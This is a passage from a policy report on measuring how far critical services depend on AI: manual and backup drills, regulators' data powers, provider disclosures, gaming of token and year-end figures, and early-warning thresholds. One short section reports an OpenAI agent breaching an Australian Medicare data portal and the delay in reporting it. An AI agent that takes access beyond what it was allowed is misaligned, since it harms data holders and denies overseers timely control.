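where A is the number of requests that normally go through the AI, S is what staff can absorb and B is what the backup can take. The result can't go below zero. If the backup can take 400 requests an hour, 50 go unmet before the cuts and 200 after them. The backup makes the centre much safer in both cases, but the cuts now quadruple the unmet requests instead of raising them by a third. And if the backup fails in the same outage, as could have happened on 3 September, the centre is back to 600.

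The length of an outage also matters. A four-hour outage after the cuts leaves 2,400 requests waiting. If the centre can handle 1,100 an hour once the AI returns, it can clear only 100 old requests each hour on top of new ones, so it needs a full day to catch up. A benefits office could tolerate that delay, but an emergency call centre would reach most of its waiting callers too late to help.

### Manual drills and switching drills

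S, how much staff can absorb, is the one number in this calculation that nobody can look up. A drill can measure it if the drill is big enough. Suppose the centre switches off AI for a tenth of the 700 requests, and staff absorb the 70 extra requests an hour both before and after the cuts. The centre would pass both drills without learning how much the cuts changed S. To find S, it has to keep giving staff more requests until a queue forms.

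A centre could do this fairly safely in five steps:

1. Pick a busy hour and a thinly staffed night, since the quietest afternoon of the week will flatter the result.
2. Hide the AI's output from staff but leave the AI running, so that a supervisor can bring it back within seconds.
3. Move requests to staff in stages, starting with those that can wait.
4. Record output, delays and mistakes at every stage. The hidden AI output helps here, because each disagreement with staff is worth checking.
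5. Stop when delays reach a limit set in advance.

Real emergency calls are a poor choice for the later stages of a test. A dispatch centre could instead replay recorded calls in a training room, although staff may work differently when they know no lives are at risk. An hour's drill is also too short to show the effects of tiredness, so an office that claims it could last a month on overtime should test this for at least a week.

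North American reliability standards already require something similar of power grid operators, who must test their backup control arrangements every year for at least two continuous hours. *The enrichment paradox* proposes fire drills that would serve a similar purpose for human skills. A control centre could combine the two by rotating the staff who take part.

A drill should also cover AI that keeps running but gives wrong answers. Sánchez describes studies in which image readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong, and one in which faulty advice misled even doctors with training in AI. A hospital could insert known errors into simulated cases and count how many the staff catch. If they catch 12 of 20, the hospital shouldn't rely on human review to catch a faulty model's errors.

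Switching drills measure B, the capacity of the backup service. The organisation sends live requests to its second supplier for a few hours, including a peak, and records how long the change took and how the two suppliers' answers compare on a fixed set of past cases. A contract with a second supplier is very little evidence by itself that the backup will work, because instructions tuned for one model may work badly with another, and an expired access key can block the switch entirely.

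### Regulators' stress tests

Financial authorities already require tests of this general kind. Since the end of March 2025, UK banks and insurers have had to be able to stay within their impact tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. DORA requires EU financial firms to test their continuity plans, including the switch to backup systems, at least once a year. In 2024 the European Central Bank gave 109 banks a scenario in which a cyberattack had damaged the databases of their core systems. All answered questions about how they would respond, and 28 also had to carry out an actual recovery test.

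These exercises cover technology failures in general, so a bank can pass all of them without switching off an AI model. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests specific to AI.

The European Central Bank's format would suit AI well. A regulator could tell every large bank that its main model provider will be unavailable for five working days, starting on the busiest day of the month. Each bank would report the unmet service for each critical function after an hour, a day and five days, and name the backup it would use. Combining the answers would show whether several banks are counting on the same spare capacity.

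A paper exercise like this is cheap enough to repeat every year, but it relies on the banks' own estimates of what their staff and backups can do. The regulator would therefore test a few banks live and compare the results with their estimates. If a bank had claimed that its staff could screen 40% of payments by hand and they managed 15%, the regulator would have good reason to test the other banks' estimates too.

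## Obtaining data from those who hold it

A regulator can order a bank to test how many payments its staff can screen by hand, because it supervises the bank. It usually has no authority over the company whose model does the screening, although that company's records might show that fifty other banks are also becoming more reliant on the model.

### Who holds what

A model's host, the company whose servers run the model, holds much of the usage data. As Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) explain in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, the host may not be the developer. When a customer uses a model from the French company Mistral on Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft receives the requests. A software vendor between the customer and the host also receives usage data, and knows which of its features sent each request.

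| Holder | Data it has | What a regulator can get now | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model companies | Tokens, tool calls, direct customers, outages | Public totals, occasional studies, answers to some legal demands | Weeks to months |
| Cloud companies | Traffic to the models they host, including other companies' models | Statements to investors; more where financial supervisors oversee them | About a quarter |
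| Software vendors | Which product calls which model, and who has bought the product | Answers to their customers' questions, lists of subprocessors | Days to weeks after a request |
| Operators of critical services | Tasks, staff rotas, results of drills | Almost anything, if the sector's regulator has inspection powers | Days for a direct demand, a year or more for many surveys |
| Nobody | Output without AI at a service that has never tried it; total use of privately run open-weight models | Nothing until somebody runs a test or a survey | Unlimited |

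Some data disappear soon after they are created. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment researcher's profile of the company, mentions that American hosts such as Fireworks offer the Chinese model Kimi K3 with "zero data retention", which normally means that the host doesn't keep the requests. The host presumably keeps token counts for billing, but nobody could later tell from its records what the tokens were used for.

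Sometimes another authority already has the data. Over a third of the supervisors that the Financial Stability Board surveyed have AI-related reporting in place, but only just over half of those that collect AI data publish even the totals. The board encourages authorities within a country to share more information with each other. A health regulator could start by asking the country's central bank what it knows about the cloud companies that serve both hospitals and banks.

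### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct power over providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission can demand any information it needs to judge whether a provider complies with the Act. If the provider refuses or gives misleading answers, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act that summer and moved several other dates, but apparently not this one, according to a May report by the compliance site Tech Jack Solutions, published before the final vote. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the amendments expand the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that handles these models.

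The Commission also has a reason to ask about business customers. It can classify a model as a systemic risk even if the model falls below the Act's threshold for training compute, and one criterion is reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The number of business users is a poor guide to dependence, because a vendor whose software runs in 300 hospitals counts as one user, just like a florist who uses the model to write a newsletter.

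The Commission would need a bolder reading of the law to demand a breakdown by sector. Providers of models with systemic risk have to assess that risk, which the Act defines to include effects of a model's reach. The Commission could argue that it can't check the assessment without knowing how much hospitals and banks use the model. A provider might contest this, and even if the Commission succeeded, it would get only one company's figures for one date. No EU regulator has a clear power to require regular figures on AI use by sector.

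The register of high-risk AI systems will arrive later than planned. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to the leasing industry association Leaseurope. The amendments also change registration itself, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Under the original text, an entry gives a system's provider, purpose and countries of sale, but not how much it is used. Public bodies also have to register their own use of many high-risk systems, so a regulator could at least use the register to find which benefits offices to visit.

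EU public bodies can demand company data under a separate law, the Data Act, when they show an exceptional need such as a public emergency, but data obtained at that point comes too late to give early warning.

### American and British powers

The US Census Bureau can require companies to answer its annual business surveys and the economic census it runs every five years. It could in principle ask companies that sell AI models to break down their sales by customers' industry. Most of its more frequent surveys are voluntary, though, and a federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office to put the same questions to ten or more organisations. A survey of a whole industry is presumed to meet that threshold, even if the industry has fewer than ten companies.

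Title 13, the law that protects census answers, also forbids the Census Bureau from giving a company's answers to a regulator. The bureau could announce that hospitals' use of AI had risen fivefold, but it couldn't tell a health regulator which hospitals accounted for the increase.

The proposed Generative AI Intensity Index wouldn't add any power to compel disclosure. Brookings presents it as a partnership in which providers aggregate and anonymise their own figures before sharing them. Providers are more likely to agree to that, but the statisticians couldn't fix the error if a provider had filed a customer under the wrong industry. Brookings mentions a planned federal AI Workforce Research Hub, which would study adoption, job losses and wages rather than how services would cope without AI.

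The Federal Trade Commission probably has the broadest power in the United States to obtain this data. It can order companies to file special reports about their business without suspecting them of an offence. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to describe their AI partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. A similar order could ask for sales by sector, but a year-long study is a slow way to track an industry whose customers can multiply their use in that time.

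State laws on the most advanced models address other risks. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain serious incidents. New York's similar law was due to take effect in January 2027. Neither requires developers to report use by sector, so no American regulator has a standing right to that breakdown.

The UK comes closest to having a legal power to require this data. Stein and colleagues point to the Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to submit specific data. But the office collects data for statistics, not supervision, and might struggle to enforce a demand for records kept in California. Financial regulators can question the firms they supervise and the critical third parties they oversee, but no specialist AI laboratory is among those third parties. The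 competition authority can demand information during a market study, but not for routine monitoring. UK regulators of hospitals, power and public offices therefore can't compel an AI company to report how much their sectors use its models.

Regulators have power over the model company's customers. A regulator could require each dispatch centre to buy only software whose vendor agrees to report which model it uses, how many calls the model handles and any planned change. The vendor would then need similar promises from the model company. Covering every contract would take years, because most centres would add the clause only when they renew, but the requirement would work even if the model company is abroad.

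### What companies disclose unasked

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI developers in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In the December 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Some of the fall may be due to the indicators and companies added since the last edition. But the researchers found that developers were especially secretive about how people use their models after release and what effects that use has, much as in 2023. IBM's openness is of limited help, because three quarters of the financial firms in Cambridge Judge Business School's survey use OpenAI.

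Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose more, and investors can sue over false statements. In October 2026, Anthropic published its plan to list on the stock market, and it had amended the plan three times by 17 November, the date of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the amendment of 2 November shows that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the twelve months to the end of September. Of these, over 1,900 brought in more than $1 million each, and about 250 more than $10 million. Sacra calculates that the 11,900 accounted for 74% of revenue and about 40 million smaller customers for the rest.

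Anthropic's revenue has become less concentrated. Reuters found that two unnamed customers supplied nearly a quarter of it in 2025, as Dina (2026) reports in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. In the first nine months of 2026, the five largest supplied about 25% and none supplied more than 10%. Sacra also puts the share of customers outside the top five at 79% for the third quarter, which leaves 21% for the top five. If these were the same five companies throughout, their share must have been about 29% in the first half of the year:

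(25% × $33.2 billion − 21% × $17.0 billion) ÷ $16.3 billion ≈ 29%

These percentages measure how much Anthropic depends on its customers, whereas a regulator wants to know how much the customers depend on Anthropic. They are still useful because some of the top five customers, which spent about $1.7 billion each in nine months, probably build Claude into products that thousands of other organisations buy. Those five names would be more useful to a regulator than the next thousand, but US accounting rules don't require a company to name even a customer that supplies over 10% of its revenue.

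The filing also shows that many customers can cut their use or end their contracts with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than one quarter's revenue. But a hospital with the right to cancel without notice may still have no other way to schedule its operating theatres. Actual switching is better evidence of whether customers can leave. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software for lawyers, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. This suggests that at least one vendor could change models and stay in business, but it doesn't show how long the change took or what got worse.

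Anthropic also estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms accounted for 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion. Strict enforcement would cut those customers off, and an operator whose vendor is among them could lose its AI even if Anthropic's service stayed up.

None of these figures separates hospitals from advertisers.

### Monitoring AI after release

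Stein and colleagues argue that governments should collect and connect information on where companies have built models into products, how people use those products, and what harm follows. Tests before release can't predict all of the harm, because it also depends on the setting. They compare their proposal to how the US Food and Drug Administration monitors a medicine after approval, when it can add a warning or withdraw the drug.

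They list data points that governments could start requesting and give a drawback for each. The right-hand column compares most of these data points with the situation at the end of 2026.

| Data point | Drawback, according to Stein and colleagues | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users and total volume | Coarse, and a survey may be enough | Some companies announce totals, with differing definitions |
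| Use by sector | May reveal gaps in the market to competitors | No government appears to collect it from providers |
| Use by region | Same | A few companies publish partial figures |
| Minutes of downtime | Competition already rewards reliability | Public status pages, usually without causes |
| Purpose of requests, such as screening CVs | May reveal gaps in the market | Companies' own studies of samples |
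| Use of tools by AI applications | May reveal proprietary information | Companies' own studies of samples |
| Incidents | Cost, and the difficulty of defining an incident | Compulsory for some models in the EU and California |

Governments have so far done the most about incidents, the last of these signals to appear. Data on use by sector could provide a much earlier signal, and Stein and colleagues suggest it specifically for finding over-reliance in critical sectors. With it, a regulator would at least know where to ask about fallback. Downtime deserves more attention than it gets. Competition may well keep average downtime low, but a regulator needs to know whether the remaining outages fall on a Friday night, when dispatch centres are busiest. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority already monitors the uptime of payment providers.

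Stein and colleagues prefer to combine voluntary and compulsory requests. Voluntary requests are quick and flexible, and the Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies. But the companies that cooperate may not be typical. Compulsory requests cover every company, but they only work if the government knows enough to ask precise questions. A year of voluntary reporting by two or three companies would be a sensible way to learn what the law should require.

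### Three months to report a breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), so the delay was at least nine weeks. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

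Rules elsewhere set much shorter limits. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives companies that sign it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California's law allows 15 days, but the incidents it covers mostly involve deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it might not have covered a breach with minor effects. Both periods start when the company discovers the incident, so a company that reviews its agents' logs every two months can meet a five-day deadline and still report a breach nine weeks after it happened.

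The breach shows regulators of critical services that operators who monitor automated access to their own systems don't have to wait for a report from the AI company. A portal's access logs record a visit when it happens, whereas the company reports an event only after noticing it, investigating it and deciding that it qualifies.

### Objections to sharing the data

AI companies can reasonably object that figures on their customers are trade secrets, since a sector breakdown might show a competitor that one company sells almost nothing to power utilities. Stein and colleagues reply that limited publication could encourage useful competition, and warn that complete secrecy has led to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety in other industries. The objection applies mainly to publication, because a regulator can monitor a sector without showing the figures to competitors. Competitors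 can already see from Anthropic's filing how many of its customers pay over $10 million.

Privacy is a serious problem for chat logs because people may have typed a diagnosis or a bank balance into them. Stein and colleagues suggest using only logs that people have agreed to donate, or analysing them with methods that hide personal details. Measuring dependence rarely requires either precaution, because a count such as the number of emergency calls that passed through a model last month contains no information about the callers.

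The amount of work depends on how many customers a provider has to classify. If Anthropic spent 15 minutes assigning an industry to each of its 11,900 largest customers, the work would take about 3,000 hours, less than two years for one person, and would cover 74% of revenue. But it would miss some of the most important customers, such as the dispatch centre in the earlier example, which spends $4,800 a year on tokens ($400 a month), about a twentieth of the $100,000 cut-off for the largest customers.

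A regulator could solve this by sending each provider a list of the country's 20 dispatch centres and their software vendors, and asking for figures on those names only. Looking up 20 centres takes an afternoon. Stein and colleagues also ask who should pay, because industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality. The public could afford to fund monitoring for a list this short.

The danger of helping attackers is harder to answer. A file showing that 14 dispatch centres share one model, and that nobody on their night shifts can work without it, is close to a plan of attack. Part of this information is already public in vendors' subprocessor lists, and a regulator can't fix the weakness without such a file. But the file would put scattered facts in one place, and the Medicare case shows that government data portals can be breached too.

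The regulator can reduce the risk by storing less. It could also keep the centres' names in one system and their weaknesses in another, under code numbers, with different staff in charge of each. It could publish the number of centres that share a supplier without naming the supplier or the centres. If it finds a centre with no fallback, it should fix the problem before publishing anything that would help an outsider guess which centre it is.

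### Aggregation thresholds and secure data rooms

The simplest rule statistical offices use is to withhold any total with fewer than a minimum number of contributors, such as three, but this doesn't protect a company that is much larger than the others. Suppose three water companies in a region use 500 million, 40 million and 10 million tokens a month, and the office publishes the total of 550 million. The second company can subtract its own 40 million and conclude that the largest uses at most 510 million, which is 2% above the true figure.

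A stricter test, the p-percent rule, allows publication only if

T − x₁ − x₂ ≥ p × x₁

where T is the total, x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, and p is the margin of error that the office wants to leave an outsider. With p at 10%, the left side is 10 million and the right side is 50 million, so the office withholds the figure. It must also withhold at least one other region. Otherwise anyone could subtract the published regions from the national total and get the 550 million back.

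A function with one dominant user or only two operators will nearly always fail the test, but secure data rooms can recover some of the lost information. In a typical data room, approved researchers analyse detailed records for an approved project on computers that don't allow copying, and staff check every table before it leaves. For example, a researcher could link the water companies' token counts to their staffing records and, if tokens per worker had tripled wherever control-room staff had left, publish that pattern without naming a company.

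The researcher still couldn't tell the water regulator which companies they were if the data was collected on the promise that it would be used only for statistics. Removing the promise would make companies less willing to answer honestly. The regulator can instead respond to the published pattern by using its own powers to ask every water company how many people on each shift can run the plant by hand.

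## Preventing and detecting gamed figures

A water company that expects trouble if it reports that nobody can run its plant by hand has a reason to count two managers and a retired engineer as able to do so. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Once a number affects people's pay, budgets or legal duties, they look for the easiest way to change the number, which may not change what it is meant to measure.

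People can game figures on AI use in either direction. Staff and companies inflate them to look advanced, which can cause false alarms. Operators and providers may deflate them to escape regulation, which can hide real danger. One company could do both, giving investors a high figure and its regulator a low one.

### Inflated token counts at Meta and Amazon

In April 2026 the press discovered "Claudeonomics", a leaderboard that a Meta employee had built to rank the company's 85,000 or so staff by token use. It gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete to be* (Munis, 2026) reports that staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per person. The top user accounted for some 281 billion, 400 times the average. The company's total works out to two trillion tokens a day, about a tenth of the traffic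 on OpenAI's entire API that spring, although the two counts may use different definitions. A contest inside one company could therefore noticeably distort a national index.

Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, asked engineers at several companies how they and their colleagues raised their counts. Many at Meta left agents running that achieved little. A Microsoft engineer asked AI questions that the documentation already answered, and had it build prototypes of features with no intention of working on them. Salesforce showed its developers the minimum they were expected to spend, and some looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average. A regulator who looks only for extreme values would miss developers who stay that close to the average.

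Amazon staff used AI agents to do needless tasks so they could climb a ranking called KiroRank. According to *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026), the company had told them that token counts wouldn't affect performance reviews, but several believed that managers looked at them anyway. They had some grounds for this belief, as *Amazon scraps AI leaderboard after workers caught cheating* (Mediaweek, 2026) mentions an employee who gamed the ranking after being told in a review that they weren't using AI enough.

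Meta's leaderboard disappeared two days after the first report, and the company said the employee had taken it down without being asked. Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* reports that Meta's engineers learned in September that token counts would no longer be part of their evaluations. Amazon also closed its leaderboard, KiroRank, which it described as an unofficial tool. According to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, Amazon now tracks how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. Running an idle agent can't raise that figure, but someone has to decide which code is meaningful.

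404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* reports that Microsoft has set limits on what its engineers can spend on AI. When employers switch from rewarding AI use to capping it, token counts may fall even though nobody has become less dependent. A regulator who tracks token totals should therefore ask the largest users when they changed their internal rules on AI use.

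### How much of the use was waste

Nobody appears to have measured what share of the tokens used at Meta or Amazon was wasted. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) calls the reports of inflation anecdotal, and its own study shows how hard the measurement would be. The study followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks and compared each person's token use with their commits (saved changes to a program's code). JetBrains had set no spending target, so the engineers had little reason to inflate their token use.

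Only 3% of tokens came from weeks in which an engineer used more than the median amount and committed no code. However, up to about two fifths of token use didn't vary with that week's commits. Token records don't distinguish the waste in that share from the research, planning and failed experiments it also includes.

The study also suggests that padding would be hard to spot. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, the engineer at the 90th percentile of token use used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as the one at the 10th. Many engineers could therefore inflate their token counts tenfold and still look normal.

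Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, simulated the incentive to use more tokens by having AI models play employees who supervise a coding agent. When the simulated employees tried to maximise tokens, the agent used about 21,100 per software repair and succeeded 48.8% of the time. When they tried to economise, it used 9,400 and succeeded 48.2% of the time. Over half the tokens in the first case therefore look wasted, but on the hardest repairs economising cut success from 39.8% to 25.0%. The simulation is also weak evidence of how people respond to a leaderboard, because the models were following instructions.

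### How banks shrink their year-end figures

The best evidence on deflated figures comes from banking. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, scores the largest banks every year on how much harm their failure could do. The score averages a bank's share of global activity across about a dozen indicators, most of which use figures from the last day of the financial year. A bank that scores 130 basis points (an average share of 1.3%) must hold extra capital, and the requirement rises with each further band of 100 points. Banks can lower their scores by "window dressing", which is cutting back some business just before the reporting date and resuming it afterwards.

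*Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) compares 15 banks that were usually just below a threshold, and so had the most to gain, with 55 that were above one or far from one, between 2010 and 2022. Before the rules requiring extra capital took effect in 2016, both groups reduced their derivatives by about 5% at year-end compared with the quarters before and after. Afterwards the 55 banks kept making cuts of about that size, while the cuts by the 15 grew to over 20% in 2019. Naylor and colleagues accounted for differences such as size and business model, and found that the rules led banks just below a threshold to cut an extra 8 percentage points. They put the total effect at about €30 trillion in the contracts' face value, or 5% of the world market, even though derivatives make up only a fifteenth of the score.

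Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, estimated quarterly scores for 166 EU banks. The scores of the systemically important ones fell by nearly 20 points on average at year-end. Without this dip, up to 13 banks would have faced tougher requirements in at least one year, including three that stayed off the list because of it. The study can't rule out that some of the dip comes from customers adjusting their own accounts in December. Naylor and colleagues' result is harder to explain that way, because customers have no reason to care how close their bank is to a threshold.

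The scores are relative, so when one bank shrinks its figures, the others' scores rise, as the ECB (2023) points out. Market shares in AI are also relative, so if one model company reported half its true volume, its rivals would look more dominant than they are.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

If a costly duty began at a known threshold, and AI providers and their customers supplied the figures themselves, they would resemble the banks in the most important respect. But few rules yet make a high figure for AI dependence costly, which is probably why nobody has published a comparable study of AI.

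Operators would also game their figures differently from banks. They are more likely to change what they report, or whose records the AI use appears in, than to cut the use itself. A bank can do without some derivatives for a few days, but a dispatch centre that relies on AI can't switch it off for the reporting week. If it could, the regulator would learn that the centre can cope without it.

Unlike banks, AI companies have an incentive not to understate their figures here, because they want investors to see rapid growth. A provider that has announced 12,000 large customers can't easily tell a supervisor that it has 4,000. A regulator can compare the two statements with almost no effort, though few announcements are detailed enough to help with a single sector.

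### Ways to hide reliance on AI

If hospitals must report every AI contract worth over $100,000 a year, a hospital group could split a $240,000 contract into three of $80,000 and report none of them. The regulator can prevent this by adding up everything the group buys from one supplier. For critical functions, though, it would do better to drop the money threshold, since the dispatch centre's small AI bill would never reach it.

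A vendor can relabel its AI as a "rules engine" or "smart workflow", and definitions of AI vary so much that the new label may not be false. Regulators can make the label irrelevant by asking about recovery times and trained staff for all the software that a critical function needs. This makes the form longer, since a dispatch centre might have to list fifteen programs instead of two.

Selling through resellers can hide how many customers a model company has. A company close to the AI Act's threshold of 10,000 business users might move its smaller customers to resellers and count each reseller as one user. The European Commission might reject that count if it noticed. Regulators could require resellers to name the final customers that provide critical services. Resellers will object that the model company could then approach those customers directly, so the names should go only to the regulator.

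An organisation that moves to a private model no longer appears in any provider's records. Many have good reasons for this, such as protecting patients' data, so the move isn't evidence of gaming. The regulator can still count the agent's actions in the function's own systems, but this takes a skilled inspector and probably a day or more at each site.

The easiest way for an operator to game the figures is to rate every AI use as non-critical. If nine hospitals rate their dose-checking software as critical and a tenth rates it as minor, the regulator can ask the tenth why, but this doesn't help if all ten understate its importance. A firmer rule would treat every AI use within a listed critical function as critical until the operator shows otherwise. Some operators would then waste time proving that minor tools, such as software for formatting meeting minutes, are not critical.

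### Approvals, rotas and drills

Measures of human involvement and fallback are open to gaming too, usually by meeting the letter of a definition.

| Measure | How to flatter it | Countermeasure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | A clerk clicks "approve" on everything | Time the approvals and plant known errors in test cases | Staff time to prepare cases |
| Length of unattended work | The agent asks a pointless question every ten minutes | Count only replies that change what the agent does | Detailed logs |
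| Staff who can work without AI | Each dispatcher takes one call by hand every six months | Require a full shift by hand | Slower service during that shift |
| Backup supplier | The organisation signs a contract and never uses it | Send live requests at a busy time | Fees and some disruption |
| Result of a drill | The best staff work a quiet hour | Let the regulator choose the time | Overtime and possible delays |

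Approval times are the easiest of these to check, because most systems already record them. A clerk who approves 900 benefit decisions in a 7.5-hour shift spends an average of 30 seconds on each. If experienced clerks need four minutes to read a file properly, this clerk is approving most of the decisions without a proper reading. But clerks could leave each file open for four minutes while they do something else, so the planted errors are the better test.

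Requiring a full shift by hand also encourages the centre to give dispatchers practice, as the regulator wants, because that is the easiest honest way to improve its figure.

### Averages instead of single dates

An organisation that halves its AI use for the last week of December halves its year-end figure but lowers its annual average by only about 1%. Garcia and colleagues recommend using averages more when scoring banks. They also cite evidence that much of the window dressing by American banks in the 1970s and 1980s stopped when regulators began to use quarterly averages.

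In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed that the largest US banks report daily averages for items they can adjust quickly, such as derivatives, and monthly averages for items that are harder to value or to trace across borders. It also proposed narrower bands for its own version of the score, because banks' scores tend to cluster just below the upper limit of a band. With narrower bands, a bank would gain less by lowering its score into the band below.

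Banks object to the cost and to some of the detail. SIFMA's *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rule*, a response from the securities industry's US trade association and other groups, asks for derivatives averages to be based on monthly rather than daily figures. It argues that daily figures would include temporary build-ups that banks regularly clear by cancelling offsetting contracts. The point is reasonable, but if banks knew the monthly dates in advance, they could temporarily improve their figures for each one.

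Averages should be easy to collect for tokens and agent actions, which are metered continuously, but they are a poor measure of fallback capacity. A dispatch centre with eight people who can work by hand on weekdays and none on Sunday nights has a healthy average, even though nobody could take over if the AI failed on a Sunday night. If the regulator always asks about Sunday nights, centres will soon staff those nights well, so it should pick a past night at random and ask for the rota.

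### Comparing providers' records with users' reports

Two parties usually record the same AI use, and only one of them may have a reason to understate it. Suppose four hospitals use the same vendor's software to check prescriptions. Each hospital reports how many prescriptions the AI checked last month, and the vendor reports how many requests it received from each hospital. Requests are a better basis for comparison than tokens, because a model update can multiply the tokens used per task.

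| Hospital | All prescriptions | AI checks, according to the hospital | Requests, according to the vendor | Requests per reported check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 | 48,000 | 105,600 | 2.2 |
| B | 40,000 | 30,000 | 63,000 | 2.1 |
| C | 50,000 | 45,000 | 103,500 | 2.3 |
| D | 90,000 | 18,000 | 165,600 | 9.2 |

At the first three hospitals, the software sends between 2.1 and 2.3 requests per check. If hospital D's software works the same way, the AI checked between

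165,600 ÷ 2.3 = 72,000 and 165,600 ÷ 2.1 ≈ 78,900

prescriptions, which is 80–88% of the total and not the 20% that D reported. D's report implies that its pharmacists check 72,000 prescriptions a month by hand. The vendor's records suggest that they check between 11,000 and 18,000, so they have far less practice than the regulator thought.

This doesn't prove that D lied, because its software may repeat failed requests or a manager may have made a mistake in the form. An inspector could settle the matter in a day by drawing 200 of D's prescriptions at random and checking each record for the AI's result. About 40 will have one if D's report is right, and 160 or more will if the vendor's records are right.

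The comparison would not reveal underreporting common to all four hospitals. If each reported only half its AI checks, every ratio would double, and the three hospitals that look honest would still not stand out. The regulator therefore needs to measure at least one ratio itself, for instance by watching the software process a hundred prescriptions. The method also fails if the vendor understates its figures to match, or if the hospital runs the model privately and no vendor sees the requests.

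The main work is matching names and agreeing on what counts as a request. This is trivial for four hospitals, but for a whole health service with dozens of vendors it could take months the first time and much less after that.

### Random audits and surprise drills

A regulator of 240 hospitals could audit 24 of them a year. If each audit took two inspectors three days, that would be 144 working days, less than one full-time job. But if the regulator drew the 24 at random each year, a hospital would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of not being audited for five years in a row. At this rate, the regulator also needs the cross-checks. It could send half its inspectors to hospitals with odd ratios and half to hospitals drawn at random. The random audits are still necessary because they catch organisations that have learned to look average, like the Salesforce developers, and show how common false reports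 are.

Surprise drills make figures for fallback capacity harder to game. With a month's notice, a dispatch centre can cancel leave and rehearse the manual procedure. If it handles 70% of calls in an announced drill and 45% in a surprise one, the lower figure is closer to what would happen in an outage. Only the staff should be surprised. A supervisor must know about the drill so that they can stop it, and the centre must be able to postpone it during a real emergency. Even with these safeguards, a surprise drill is riskier for the public than an announced one, so one a year at each centre might be enough.

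### Separating warnings from penalties

A hospital that faces a fine for having nobody on the night shift who can work without AI will be tempted to claim falsely that it has someone. The regulator should therefore not punish honest reports of weaknesses, but should penalise false reports and failure to fix a known weakness by an agreed date. It should also keep the warning indicators out of league tables, funding formulas and managers' bonuses.

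Separating measurement from punishment means the regulator will sometimes know that a service is fragile and not punish anyone for it, which would be hard to defend after a fatal outage. A promise to keep the two separate may not be enough either, as Amazon found when its staff doubted that token counts wouldn't affect their reviews. American aviation uses a separate institution. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, collects their confidential safety reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A similar body for AI could collect reports not only from managers but also from dispatchers and nurses, who know which approvals are nominal and have less reason to protect the figures.

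## Turning indicators into warnings

Suppose a dispatch centre honestly reports that nine people on its Saturday night shift can take calls without AI, down from fourteen five quarters ago. The regulator still needs a threshold to decide whether nine is a reason to act.

A good threshold misses few failures, raises few false alarms and gives enough time to act. If a dispatch centre needs six months to train a dispatcher to work by hand, a warning three months ahead comes too late. Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, in *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, also want a signal that stays on as a crisis approaches and is easy to interpret, because policymakers are likely to ignore one they can't easily interpret. House prices alone are a poor signal because their growth tends to slow shortly before a banking crisis, which looks much like a healthy correction.

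### How economists choose a threshold

Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart published the "signals approach" in 1998 to predict currency crises, in which a currency suddenly loses much of its value or a central bank uses up its reserves defending it. Kaminsky and Reinhart also applied the approach to banking crises. Researchers track an indicator, such as export growth, and count a signal whenever it crosses a threshold. They then sort every past month into one of four groups.

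| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A | B |
| No signal | C | D |

The noise-to-signal ratio compares how often the indicator gives a signal in calm months with how often it does so before crises:

noise-to-signal ratio = [B ÷ (B + D)] ÷ [A ÷ (A + C)]

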